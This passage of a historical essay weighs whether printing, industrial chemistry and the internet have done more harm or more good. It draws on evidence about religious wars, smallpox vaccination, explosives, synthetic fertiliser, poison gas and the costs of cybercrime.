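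### Pamphlets and religious war

Far fewer people were executed for witchcraft than died in Europe's religious wars, and printing's role in the religious division that preceded those wars is clearer than its role in the witch trials. Martin Luther published 30 works between 1517 and 1520, and together they sold over 300,000 copies. Zhao cites an estimate that German presses printed about ten million copies of pamphlets between 1518 and 1530.

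Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, compared cities with and without a press by 1500, again using distance from Mainz to allow for other differences. A press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The published version (2014) keeps the 1600 figure as a minimum. The decline makes sense, because presses became common everywhere and princes increasingly decided their subjects' religion. Zhao's objection to the distance method applies here too, and Luther's writings reached Basel, near the edge of the Empire, within two months. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, also warn against assuming that what happened in Germany happened elsewhere.

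Even if Rubin is right that printing helped make cities Protestant, that would not show that it caused wars. The Hussites, religious rebels in Bohemia, fought a series of wars from 1419 to 1434 without printed pamphlets. A treaty in 1555 kept most of the German lands at peace for about sixty years despite the religious split. The Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, was partly a struggle over the power of the Habsburg emperors, and Catholic France eventually fought on the same side as Protestant Sweden.

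Still, the Thirty Years' War killed so many people that even a small share of the blame would matter. Most estimates fall between four and eight million deaths, the majority from hunger and disease. If printing were responsible for 1% of five million deaths, that would be 50,000 people, more than the total executed for witchcraft.

Dittmar suggests that the wars printing helped to spread may also have cancelled out its benefit to trade. He found that the early printing cities' lead in growth, about 20 percentage points by 1600, had shrunk to 7 by 1800. In Germany and the Netherlands, where much of the fighting took place, the early printing cities had fallen behind others by then.

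### Medicine without cures

Printers published medical books from the start, but for most of this period doctors had few treatments that worked. Cheaper books on bloodletting led doctors to bleed more patients. In 1543 Andreas Vesalius published far better drawings of the human body, which changed how doctors understood anatomy but did not help anyone cure plague or smallpox. Quarantine, one of the few measures that did save lives, was older than printing. The port of Ragusa began isolating travellers from plague areas in 1377.

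Printing sometimes spread harmful medical advice before it spread the correction. In 1514 the Italian surgeon Giovanni da Vigo published a popular textbook that described gunshot wounds as poisoned and recommended burning them with hot oil. Ambroise Paré, a young French army surgeon, followed this advice until he ran out of oil during a campaign in the 1530s. He dressed the remaining wounds with egg yolk, rose oil and turpentine, and lay awake expecting those men to die. In the morning they were resting comfortably, while the men whose wounds he had burned were feverish and in pain. Paré published the result in 1545, in French so that ordinary surgeons could read it.

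Readers had waited 31 years for the correction, which came from a lucky accident. No doctor could have found it by reading more, because the error was in the books. Somebody had to try something else and compare the results, and printing made such trials easier to report but not more common.

Even a good remedy in print could go unused. James Lind, a British naval surgeon, tested six treatments for scurvy on twelve sailors in 1747 and found that oranges and lemons worked best. He published the result in 1753, but the Admiralty did not order a regular issue of lemon juice until 1795. Lind was partly to blame for the delay, since he recommended boiling the juice down, which destroys much of the vitamin C.

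### Smallpox

Smallpox was the first major killer that people could prevent with a method they might read about in print. By a common estimate, it killed about 400,000 Europeans a year in the late eighteenth century, or roughly as many every six weeks as the witch trials killed in three centuries.

People in parts of Asia and Africa had long practised inoculation, deliberately infecting healthy people with material from a smallpox sore. The illness that followed was usually mild, and the person was then immune. In 1714 the Royal Society in London published an account of the practice by Emanuel Timoni, a doctor in Constantinople. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, who had seen it there, had her daughter inoculated in London in 1721.

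That same year smallpox struck Boston. The minister Cotton Mather had heard about inoculation from Onesimus, an African man he had enslaved, and had then read Timoni's account. He persuaded the doctor Zabdiel Boylston to try it. Of about 240 people whom Boylston inoculated, 6 died, or 2.5%. Of nearly 5,900 who caught the disease naturally, 844 died, or about 14%. The two groups were not strictly comparable, but the difference in death rates was large. A new Boston newspaper, the *New-England Courant*, spent its first months attacking inoculation.

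Inoculated people could pass smallpox on, so inoculating part of a town could start an outbreak among the rest. Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, removed most of that danger by using cowpox, a much milder disease. He published his evidence in 1798, with coloured plates to show other doctors what a successful vaccination looked like. Within about five years, doctors were vaccinating people across Europe and in the Americas.

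Print helped spread smallpox vaccination because doctors had an effective method to copy. They also needed live cowpox material, which dried out and spoiled on long journeys. A Spanish expedition of 1803 kept it alive across the Atlantic by vaccinating orphan boys in turn, each from the sores of the one before. In Sweden, smallpox deaths fell by roughly 90% within a generation.

### Which came first?

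The protection lag varied a good deal from one harm to another. The dates for wide use are approximate.

| Harm | Usable from | Protection | In wide use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile siege cannon | 1494 | Bastioned walls | About 1550 in Italy | About 55 years |
| Printed guide to witch trials | 1487 | Courts that demanded better evidence | About 1690 in western Europe | About 200 years |
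| Mass religious pamphlets | 1517 | Treaty rights for religious minorities | 1648 in the German lands | About 130 years |
| Smallpox | Long before printing | Vaccination | About 1810 | About 360 years after Gutenberg |

Bastions had the shortest lag and owed almost nothing to printing. Rulers and towns understood the danger, had builders who could deal with it and were willing to pay. Smallpox took longest because nobody in Europe knew how to prevent it, so there was no method for printed books to spread.

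Persecution, unlike medicine, needed no new discoveries. A judge with a copy of the *Malleus* already had a prison, a torturer and people to accuse. Printing therefore helped persecutors almost at once, but helped doctors only after science had advanced.

The lives saved outnumber the lives lost only if the count continues past 1800. If smallpox vaccination prevented nine-tenths of 400,000 deaths a year, it would have taken about fourteen years to save five million people, roughly the toll of the Thirty Years' War. Printing was only partly responsible for both the war and the lives saved by vaccination. Vaccination also came too late to compensate the ten or so generations who lived between Gutenberg and Jenner.

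## Chemistry since 1800: explosives, poison gas, fertiliser and medicines

Chemistry can create substances that have never existed before, whereas printing could spread only existing knowledge. Eugenio Llanos and colleagues searched a database of millions of published reactions for new compounds. *To the Very Core of Chemistry* (2019), a summary from MPI MiS, the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig where members of the team worked, reports that the number of new compounds published each year grew by about 4.4% a year between 1800 and 2015. At that rate the annual number doubles every 16 years, as *Spaces of mathematical chemistry* also reports, and rises about ten-thousandfold over the period.

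Both world wars sharply cut the output of new compounds, but it returned to its earlier growth trend after each war. The theory of how atoms link together, developed around 1860, made output steadier without changing its long-run growth. The number of new compounds is an imperfect measure of progress because chemists tend to start from the same few familiar substances, and Chemistry World reports an analysis which found that they are discovering fewer and fewer new types of reaction.

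It is an even poorer guide to harm, because most of the substances that mattered in war were old. Carl Scheele made chlorine in 1774 and John Davy made phosgene in 1812, but no army used either as a weapon until 1915. Protective uses could take just as long. Chemists had known of ether for about three centuries before a dentist used it to put a surgical patient to sleep. Most of these changes came when somebody thought of a new use for an old substance, or when factories learned to make it by the ton.

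### High explosives

Ascanio Sobrero, a chemist in Turin, made nitroglycerine in 1847 and was so alarmed by it that he later said he was almost ashamed of the discovery. Alfred Nobel's family began making it for miners in the 1860s. In 1864 an explosion at their works in Stockholm killed his younger brother Emil and several other people. Three years later Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, which was much safer to carry and handle than nitroglycerine.

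Tunnel builders adopted dynamite quickly. Crews using gunpowder had needed about 13 years to dig 13 kilometres through the Alps near Mont Cenis. With dynamite and better drills, crews dug the 15-kilometre St Gotthard tunnel in under eight years. From 1879, doctors also gave tiny doses of nitroglycerine to patients with heart pain. Nobel's own doctors prescribed it to him in 1896, the last year of his life.

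Armies took longer to benefit. They used dynamite to demolish bridges and walls, but it was too sensitive to fire from a gun. In the late 1880s the French and British armies began filling shells with picric acid, which dyers had used since the 1840s to colour silk yellow. By then, miners had been using high explosives for about twenty years. Nobel told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. He expected armies that could destroy each other in a second to disband, but the First World War proved him wrong.

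Protection against the new shells lagged by nearly thirty years and was never complete. Engineers rebuilt forts in concrete, but in August 1914 German howitzers took less than two weeks to break the ring of forts around Liège. Stronger concrete held up much better at Verdun in 1916. Soldiers dug trenches, spread out and, from 1915, wore steel helmets, but artillery still killed more of them than any other weapon.

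Mines and quarries still use most of the explosives made in peacetime. This use is peaceful but only partly protective. A tunnel or a copper mine makes people richer and may save lives indirectly, but it does not prevent deaths the way a vaccine does. Nitrogen is a much clearer example of how this branch of chemistry protects people.

### Ammonia for fields and guns

Crops and explosives both need reactive nitrogen. Air is 78% nitrogen, but plants cannot use the gas directly. Nineteenth-century European farmers and explosives makers therefore depended on South American guano (bird droppings) and later on Chilean nitrate. Travis (2015), in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*, explains that the best guano had run out by 1880 and that many people feared the nitrate would run out too. A few companies also controlled the nitrate supply, which gave German industry another reason to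 look for a substitute.

In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen on a laboratory bench. Carl Bosch, of the dye company BASF, turned this into an industrial process, and in September 1913 the company's new factory at Oppau began making fertiliser. At the end of August 1914, a month into the First World War, Bosch told Haber that he did not expect to expand the factory much.

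The German army had planned for a short war and held only small stocks of nitrate. In December the British navy sank a German squadron near the Falkland Islands, and from then on the blockade cut Germany off from Chile. The government offered BASF six million marks to expand, and by January 1916 Oppau was making 80 tons of ammonia a day, four times as much as before. *1914*, part of BASF's own company history, acknowledges that a product created to feed a growing population went to the explosives industry.

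Accounts differ on how much this factory affected the war. The German Chemical Society (GDCh) page *Haber-Bosch process* says the war would very likely have been shorter and less devastating without industrial ammonia. The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch* goes further and says it would have been considerably shorter. Travis rejects the popular belief that Haber's factories almost alone kept Germany fighting, and traces that belief partly to propaganda.

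The figures support Travis for the early part of the war. Germany used about 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, of which 116,000 came from Chile, 92,000 from gasworks and only 4,000 from Oppau. When the government needed more, it also paid for large new factories that used the rival cyanamide process, which was better established but needed much more electricity. By the end of the war, Haber's process may have supplied nearly half of Germany's munitions. Without it, Germany would have had to build more cyanamide plants, find the coal to power them, and take even more nitrogen from farmers. That could well have shortened the war, though nobody can say by how much. The Allies used Chilean nitrate throughout the war, so Haber's process was important to Germany mainly because of the blockade.

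The same factory could supply material for explosives or fertiliser, and for four years the German government mostly chose explosives for the army. This left farmers with less fertiliser. Harvests fell, and hunger contributed to the deaths of several hundred thousand German civilians during the blockade.

### Half of humanity

Most of the benefit to farming came after 1950. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) estimates that synthetic nitrogen fed 44% of the world's people in 2000 and 48% in 2008. The number of people supported by a hectare of farmland rose from 1.9 in 1908 to 4.3 a century later, mainly because of this nitrogen. The geographer Vaclav Smil had earlier estimated that it fed about 40% of people at the end of the twentieth century.

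These percentages depend on a guess about how well farmers would have done without the extra nitrogen. Erisman assumes that other improvements would have raised yields by 20% between 1950 and 2000. If plant breeding and irrigation could have raised them more, the share is too high. The Chemical Engineer's article implies a lower share. It suggests that without the process the world could produce about two-thirds as much food as it does now. Of 8.2 billion people, that would mean the process feeds about 2.7 billion.

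Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) estimates that synthetic fertiliser feeds roughly half of humanity, or about 4 billion people. Its figures for recent years assume that the share has stayed at 48% since 2008. That assumption seems reasonable, because Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* gives a figure of 3.8 billion, based on more recent work.

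The fertiliser also does harm. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, but people ate only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in crops, milk and meat. Much of the rest polluted air and water. Erisman doubts that ammonia synthesis was clearly beneficial overall, which seems too pessimistic given how many people depend on it.

That dependence is also a weakness. According to Rural 21 (2023), 1.78 billion people eat food that relies on imported fertiliser or fertiliser made with imported natural gas. A blockade like the one that threatened Germany's supply of explosives in 1914 could now cause hunger in many countries at once.

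### Poison gas and the mask

Haber also led Germany's work on poison gas. Governments had agreed at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 not to use poison weapons, but several experimented with gases anyway. Early tear gas attacks had so little effect that the British and Indian troops under fire in October 1914 did not notice the gas. Haber proposed chlorine, which German dye factories already made in bulk. German commanders believed the Allies lacked the chemical industry to retaliate with gas.

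On 22 April 1915 German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres, and unprotected French and Algerian soldiers fled. Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, puts the deaths at between 800 and 1,400 and describes the still-repeated figure of 5,000 as Allied propaganda. The Germans had expected so little from the attack that they had no reserves ready to exploit the gap in the line.

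The Allies improvised protection within days, starting with wet cloth pads. By the end of June the British army had 2.5 million treated hoods. In December it stopped a German phosgene attack with an improved hood issued just in time. The Small Box Respirator, a rubber mask connected to a filter, followed in autumn 1916, and within five months every British soldier at the front had one. The protection lag was therefore a few weeks for a poor mask and about 21 months for a really good one.

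The Germans also underestimated Allied industry. Britain attacked with chlorine at Loos only five months after Ypres, although the wind blew some of it back. The gas reportedly killed seven British soldiers and no Germans.

Mustard gas, which the Germans introduced in July 1917, was harder to protect against because it burned the skin. After the first bombardment, British clearing stations admitted 2,143 men, of whom 95 died. Jones calculates that the Germans fired about 500 shells for each death. The gas disabled far more people than it killed. From July 1917 until the end of the war, British clearing stations admitted about 161,000 gas casualties, and 1.2% of them died there.

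Haber reportedly warned that Germany should use mustard gas only if it was sure of winning within a year, because by then the Allies would be making their own. The Allies were making it within a year. By November 1918 the United States could produce 1,600 tonnes of chemical weapons a month, and German factories could not have replaced contaminated uniforms fast enough.

Estimates of total gas deaths vary fivefold. Jones gives about 18,000, under 0.2% of battlefield deaths. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, gives about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million casualties. Much of the difference is in the estimates for Russia, whose soldiers got good masks late and whose records are poor. The historian L. F. Haber, Fritz Haber's son, was more cautious in *The Poisonous Cloud* (1986). 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* (2016) reproduces his count of 496,000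 killed and wounded in the four countries with dependable data (France, Germany, Britain and the United States).

In the First World War, gas weakened soldiers even when masks protected them from it. Those who wore masks for hours were exhausted and fought badly, and gunners on both sides used gas largely to force the enemy to put them on. One British officer wrote that a mask "makes you only half a man". L. F. Haber judged gas a failure because masks reduced its effect and it never decided the outcome of the war. He is right about deaths, but a count of deaths doesn't include this exhaustion. All the main armies were planning to use more gas in 1919.

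Protection against gas also went mainly to soldiers of industrial countries. Italian aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and the Japanese army used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. Few of the victims had masks. In Europe during the Second World War, both sides had masks and could retaliate, and neither used gas on the battlefield against its main enemies.

### Nerve agents from insecticide research

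In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for new insecticides at I.G. Farben, the company that BASF, Bayer and other German dye makers had formed in 1925. Tabun was so poisonous that a trace of it made him and his assistant ill. German law required companies to report discoveries of military value, so the army soon learned of it. Sarin, another nerve agent, followed in 1938.

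Germany built a factory and made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, but never used it in battle. Otto Ambros, one of the company's chemists, reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. The Allies had none, and did not know such weapons existed until they captured German shells in the spring of 1945. If Germany had used tabun in 1944, Allied doctors would have faced an unknown poison. Protection took longer to develop than it had for chlorine because secrecy kept the Allies from preparing an antidote.

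In the 1950s researchers developed antidotes, and armies later issued them to soldiers in injectors. Civilians rarely had any. Nicholls, in a table for Scientists for Global Responsibility, gives rough figures of 20,000 Iranians killed by Iraqi nerve agents from 1984 onwards, 5,000 Kurds killed in 1988, and 400 to 1,400 people killed at Ghouta in Syria in 2013. The first two figures are very uncertain. By the time of these attacks, the poisons had existed for about fifty years or more, as had gas masks, which would have saved many of the victims.

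Insecticide research also protected people. In 1939, three years after Schrader's discovery, the Swiss chemist Paul Müller found that DDT killed insects. DDT stopped a typhus epidemic in Naples in the winter of 1943 to 1944 and later prevented a great many deaths from malaria. Schrader's work also produced insecticides that farmers still use. Some were so dangerous that accidental and deliberate poisonings with farm chemicals have killed far more people than nerve agents have in war. Governments could reduce these deaths, and Sri Lanka's suicide rate fell by about 70% after it banned the most dangerous farm chemicals.

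### Murder with a commercial fumigant

The deadliest use of a poison gas was the Nazis' murder of people in extermination camps with Zyklon B, a cyanide-based fumigant. A German company had sold it since the 1920s for killing insects in ships, grain stores and clothing. Haber's institute had worked on cyanide fumigants after the First World War. The product also protected people from typhus by killing the lice that spread it.

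In 1941 the SS began using Zyklon B to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. By late 1944 the SS had killed about a million people with it there and in a few other camps, nearly all of them Jews. That is at least eleven times as many as gas killed in the First World War. The SS also kept using it to delouse clothing and barracks at Auschwitz.

The SS needed no new chemistry to murder people with Zyklon B. The fumigant had been on sale for nearly two decades, and pest controllers across Europe had used it without deliberately killing anyone. It became a means of mass murder when a state decided to kill people it already held prisoner. The Nazis murdered most of their other Jewish victims through shooting, engine exhaust, starvation or disease. If Zyklon B had not existed, the SS would very probably have used those methods more.

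Masks and antidotes could not help the victims either, because the guards controlled everything they had. The gassings at Auschwitz stopped only as the Soviet army approached. Haber, who was born Jewish, had left Germany in 1933 and died the following year. Members of his extended family died in the camps.

This case strongly supports the view that institutions matter more than inventions, at least for the worst deliberate killing. It also shows why a list of dangerous new compounds would have been a poor warning, since anyone looking for the chemical threat of the 1940s would have focused on tabun, which killed hardly anyone in that war.

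### Anaesthetics, clean water and drugs

Chemists began helping doctors well before they helped gunners. In 1846 the dentist William Morton used ether on a surgical patient in Boston, and chloroform followed a year later. Patients no longer had to be awake during an amputation, but it is less clear that many more of them survived, because surgeons attempted longer operations and infection still killed a large share of patients.

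Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, used carbolic acid, a product of coal tar, to prevent infection. Before he adopted it, 16 of 35 amputation patients died (46%), and afterwards 6 of 40 died (15%). The numbers are small and he was comparing different years, but other surgeons who used antiseptic methods also saw large falls in infection.

Explosives makers also needed carbolic acid, now usually called phenol, to make picric acid, and drug companies needed it to make aspirin. In 1915 German agents in the United States secretly bought up phenol from a factory owned by Thomas Edison to keep it from Allied munitions makers. The American branch of the German company Bayer turned much of it into aspirin.

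Chlorine also had a protective use before it became a weapon. In 1897 engineers used a chlorine compound to disinfect the water supply of Maidstone in England during a typhoid epidemic. In 1908, seven years before the gas attack at Ypres, Jersey City became the first American city to chlorinate its water continuously.

Economists disagree about how many lives filtering and chlorinating water saved. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that the two treatments accounted for nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later re-examined the data, corrected some errors and found a much smaller effect, mostly from filters. Clean water certainly prevented typhoid, but Cutler and Miller's estimate is probably too high.

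The dye industry began in 1856, when William Perkin, an 18-year-old student in London, tried to make quinine, the treatment for malaria, and got a purple dye instead. German companies came to dominate the business, and their chemists and factories later produced drugs as well as explosives and poison gas. The German doctor Paul Ehrlich noticed that some dyes stain germs but not the tissue around them, and reasoned that a drug might attack germs just as selectively. His search for such a drug led in 1910 to Salvarsan, the first really effective treatment for syphilis.

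In 1932 Gerhard Domagk, working at I.G. Farben, found that a red dye called Prontosil cured infected mice. French scientists then showed that the active part of the dye was sulfanilamide, which a student had first made in 1908. Its patent had expired, so any company could make it cheaply. Seema Jayachandran and colleagues estimated in 2010 that sulfa drugs cut American deaths in childbirth by 24% to 36% between 1937 and 1943, before penicillin was widely available.

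In 1932 the same company found a drug that saved mothers, and in 1936 it found a nerve agent. It also part-owned the firm behind Zyklon B. The chemists who worked on the drug and the nerve agent had much the same training and equipment. Weapons research occasionally led to medicines, too. During the Second World War, doctors at Yale studying relatives of mustard gas noticed that these compounds destroyed white blood cells. In 1942 they gave one to a patient with lymphoma, and it became the first modern chemotherapy drug.

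### Deaths from gas and explosives, and people fed

Nobody has counted the people killed by explosives since 1850, so any figure is rough. The two world wars killed about 25 million soldiers in combat, and all the other wars since 1850 killed perhaps 10 million people in battle. If shells, bombs and mines caused half of those deaths, the total is about 17.5 million. Modern cartridges also depend on nitrogen compounds, so bullets could count too. Including deaths from bullets and civilians killed in air raids raises the total to about 40 million.

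| | Low estimate | High estimate | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from gas in the First World War | 18,000 | 90,000 | Poor Russian records |
| Deaths from explosives since 1850 | 17.5 million | 40 million | Whether to count bullets and air-raid victims |
| People now fed by synthetic nitrogen | 2.7 billion | 4 billion | How far farming would have improved anyway |

Erisman gives a much higher figure for harm, linking ammonia synthesis to 100 to 150 million deaths in armed conflicts in the twentieth century. That range comes from a single website's tally of war deaths. A total that large must include many people who died from starvation, disease or massacres in which explosives hardly mattered. It also includes soldiers killed by munitions made with nitrate mined in Chile.

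The first comparison in the table is fairly reliable. Explosives killed at least 190 times as many people as gas did in the First World War, although gas has the worse reputation. Explosives killed more partly because armies used far more of them, but gas was also less deadly by weight. Armies fired about 2 million tons of high explosive, and Fitzgerald puts gas production at 124,000 tons. Even the high estimate of gas deaths comes to less than one per ton. If shells and bombs killed only 3 million people, explosives killed 1.5 per ton.

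Chemistry helps feed billions more people than it has helped kill, but that difference means little because the two figures measure different things. The deaths happened over more than a century, while the people fed are alive now. If Haber had failed, most of them would not have starved. Many would never have been born, and others would have eaten less meat. Synthetic nitrogen has certainly prevented famines, but nobody knows how many of the 4 billion people would have died early without it.

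Fertiliser might also have come without the war, and without Haber. The Oppau factory opened in peacetime to serve farmers, and two rival processes were already working. Those processes needed a lot of electricity, so without Haber's, fertiliser would have cost more and spread more slowly. Our World in Data reasonably concludes that neither manure nor nitrogen-fixing crops such as beans could have come close to replacing synthetic nitrogen. But other chemists had been trying to make ammonia for years before Haber succeeded, and one of them would probably have managed it eventually. In that case Haber and Bosch deserve credit for only perhaps a decade or two of the extra food.

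But wartime spending also built enormous ammonia factories that could make fertiliser afterwards, and the war convinced Britain, France, Italy and the United States that they needed their own. Some of the food people eat today may therefore be a result of the arms race, which makes it hard to assess the effects of fertiliser and munitions separately.

Synthetic ammonia may also have prolonged the war, which by Fitzgerald's figures killed 9 to 10 million people in just over four years, or more than 2 million a year. If the ammonia kept Germany fighting for one extra year, it contributed to about 2 million deaths, including those from bullets, hunger and disease. The number might be far smaller if Travis is right that other sources of nitrogen could have filled much of the gap.

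### Which meaning of "favoured destruction" fits chemistry?

Chemistry does not support the claim that total harm rose more than total protection. A rough estimate is enough to show this. Even if rival inventions would have supplied 90% of the nitrogen anyway, the remaining 10% would still feed at least 270 million people, nearly seven times the high estimate for deaths from explosives. If only one in seven of those people would have died early without it, the number of lives saved would about equal that estimate of deaths. This comparison leaves out antiseptics, clean water, sulfa drugs and the people whom synthetic nitrogen fed in earlier decades.

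The claim that weapons came sooner than protections has only a little more support. Miners used dynamite before armies had high-explosive shells, farmers used synthetic ammonia before it went into munitions, and cities chlorinated their water before anyone attacked a trench with chlorine. Good gas masks arrived less than two years after that first attack. The exceptions are shells, against which protection stayed partial, and nerve agents, which only one country knew about for almost a decade.

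Chemistry gave small groups new weapons, including the dynamite that anarchists used in the nineteenth century and the sarin that a cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But states caused nearly all the deaths described here.

The claim about cost fits best, but mainly where victims had little protection. High explosives made it much cheaper to kill people in the open or in ordinary buildings, and no equally cheap protection followed. A government can give every soldier a gas mask, but it cannot put every house under several metres of concrete. Cyanide and nerve agents were also cheap ways to kill unprotected people. The advantage is much less clear between well-equipped armies. High-explosive shells broke the forts at Liège, but they also stopped repeated attacks on the Western Front, where neither side could advance far for most of the next four years.

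## The internet: cyberattacks, terrorism and public health

Printing and chemistry gave people new ways to harm things that already existed, while the internet also became a target itself. Once hospitals, banks and pipelines depend on connected computers, an attacker on another continent can stop them working. The internet also spreads knowledge and persuasive material that people use to cause harm offline, for example to plan a bombing or urge their neighbours to burn down a refugee shelter. Assessing these two kinds of harm requires different evidence. Attacks on computers have caused large financial losses but few known deaths. What people read online is linked to many more deaths, but some of them would have happened anyway.

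### From the Morris worm to NotPetya

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It destroyed no files, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until they slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University to warn people about security flaws and coordinate repairs.

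Worms caused far greater financial losses once ordinary households were online. Tom Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats* lists 21 attacks since 1998 that each hit many organisations and cost at least $800 million in 2023 prices. Together they cost about $310 billion over 25 years, about 93% of it between 1998 and 2008. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for $132 billion.

Johansmeyer admits that many of his figures come from news sites and company blogs that do not explain their methods. Without SoBig and MyDoom, about 88% of the remaining loss still falls before 2009, so the early peak would remain even if those two estimates were wrong, as long as the other early estimates are roughly right.

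The worst year since then was 2017. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret for spying, until somebody stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. The WannaCry worm used the flaw 59 days after Microsoft released a fix in March, and British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. NotPetya followed in June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The American government put the damage at $10 billion. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts Ukraine's share at $560 million at most, so about 94% of the cost fell outside Ukraine.

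Johansmeyer calculates that the two attacks together did about a fifth as much economic damage as Hurricane Ida in 2021. He later listed 24 events in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, and estimated that those caused by states cost $40 billion over 26 years.

Other evidence suggests that large attacks are getting worse again. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Johansmeyer's list also leaves out attacks on a single company, however much they cost. One such attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks in 2025 and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion.

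Deaths from cyberattacks are harder to trace. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a cyberattack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death. Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, killed between 42 and 67 older American hospital patients from 2016 to 2021.

### What cybercrime costs

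In 2011 a report for the British government estimated that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. Few experts believed it, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group that included Ross Anderson to find out what was known. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) counted separately what criminals earned, what victims lost, what society lost indirectly and what everyone spent on defence. The group collected the best figure they could find for each crime. Where they had only British data, they multiplied by 20 to estimate the global figure, because Britain produced about 5% of world output.

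| Type of cost | Estimated world total per year |
|---|---|
| Tax fraud | $125 billion |
| Welfare fraud | $20 billion |
| Online card fraud | $4.2 billion |
| Phishing (fake messages that steal bank passwords) | $320 million |
| Users' spending on cleaning up infected computers | $10 billion |
| Companies' general defences | $10 billion |
| Antivirus software | $3.4 billion |
| Police work against cybercrime | $400 million |

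Anderson and colleagues refused to add these estimates up because some were little better than guesses, but the pattern was still clear. Old frauds that had moved online, such as tax fraud, cost each citizen hundreds of dollars a year, while new computer crimes cost less than a dollar. Defending against the new crimes cost perhaps ten times as much as criminals earned from them.

Spam was the extreme case of defenders spending more than criminals earned. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world spent over $1 billion blocking spam. If a third of that spending was due to this network, defenders paid more than $120 for every dollar the spammers made. Anderson and colleagues concluded that governments should spend less on antivirus software and more on arresting people.

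Seven years later, much the same group repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and got broadly the same result. About half of all property crime had moved online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for much more online.

A newer estimate is much larger, partly because it covers more. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, then added spending on security. It put the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The central figure is less than half a per cent of world output.

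The range is wide because most victims never tell anyone. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, and the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one. Assuming losses are proportional to the size of the economy, the world total is about $630 billion if victims report a tenth of their losses and $70 billion if they report nine-tenths.

The FBI's 2025 figures are higher again. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives just over a million complaints, up from 288,000 in 2015 according to ASIS International. Most of the losses, $17.7 billion, came from fraud, in which criminals trick victims into paying. Reported ransomware losses were only $32.3 million, but Security Point Break (2026) explains that victims often leave out lost business and repairs, which can cost far more than the ransom. In 2024 the American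 company Change Healthcare paid a $22 million ransom, and the attack cost its owner about $3 billion.

The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Scaled up to the world economy, that would be about $560 billion, well above the $400 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues allow for all losses and repairs. Older figures don't establish a trend either. In 2018 the antivirus company McAfee and a Washington think tank estimated the cost at $600 billion. Compared with the 2026 estimate, that would suggest cybercrime had fallen, which hardly anyone believes.

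These totals are all incomplete. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) estimates what identity theft cost people in money, time and health care after data breaches at two American companies. Even the lowest estimates for the two breaches were 5 and 16 times what the companies paid in settlements.

### Why the losses stayed small

Breaking into a computer is often easier than making money from it. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that hijacked computers earned their controllers at most 50 cents each per year, so a network of 20,000 brought in at most about $190 a week. Thieves who reach a bank account still have to move the money before anyone notices. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop thefts totalling $1.16 billion and froze 58% of the money.

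Victims of cyberattacks can also undo much of the damage. NotPetya wiped out most of Maersk's computer systems, but the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, whereas a bombed port would have taken years to rebuild. Maersk was lucky that a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one copy of some essential data, because no other copy survived.

States could do more damage than criminals, but they have reasons to hold back. CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* argues that governments will risk being caught when they spy, but not when they might provoke massive retaliation.

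The low losses are therefore weak evidence about which side has the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Scholars lean towards attackers but do not agree. Published estimates of the cost of an attack differ by a factor of a million, too much to calculate a useful ratio of attack costs to defence costs.

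Secrecy makes this worse, because companies hide break-ins to protect their reputations and victims of successful spying don't know it happened. In 2024 American agencies announced that Chinese government hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare to disrupt the infrastructure in a future conflict. The hackers had done almost no damage so far, and nobody outside the two governments can say how much they could have done.

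### Terrorists online

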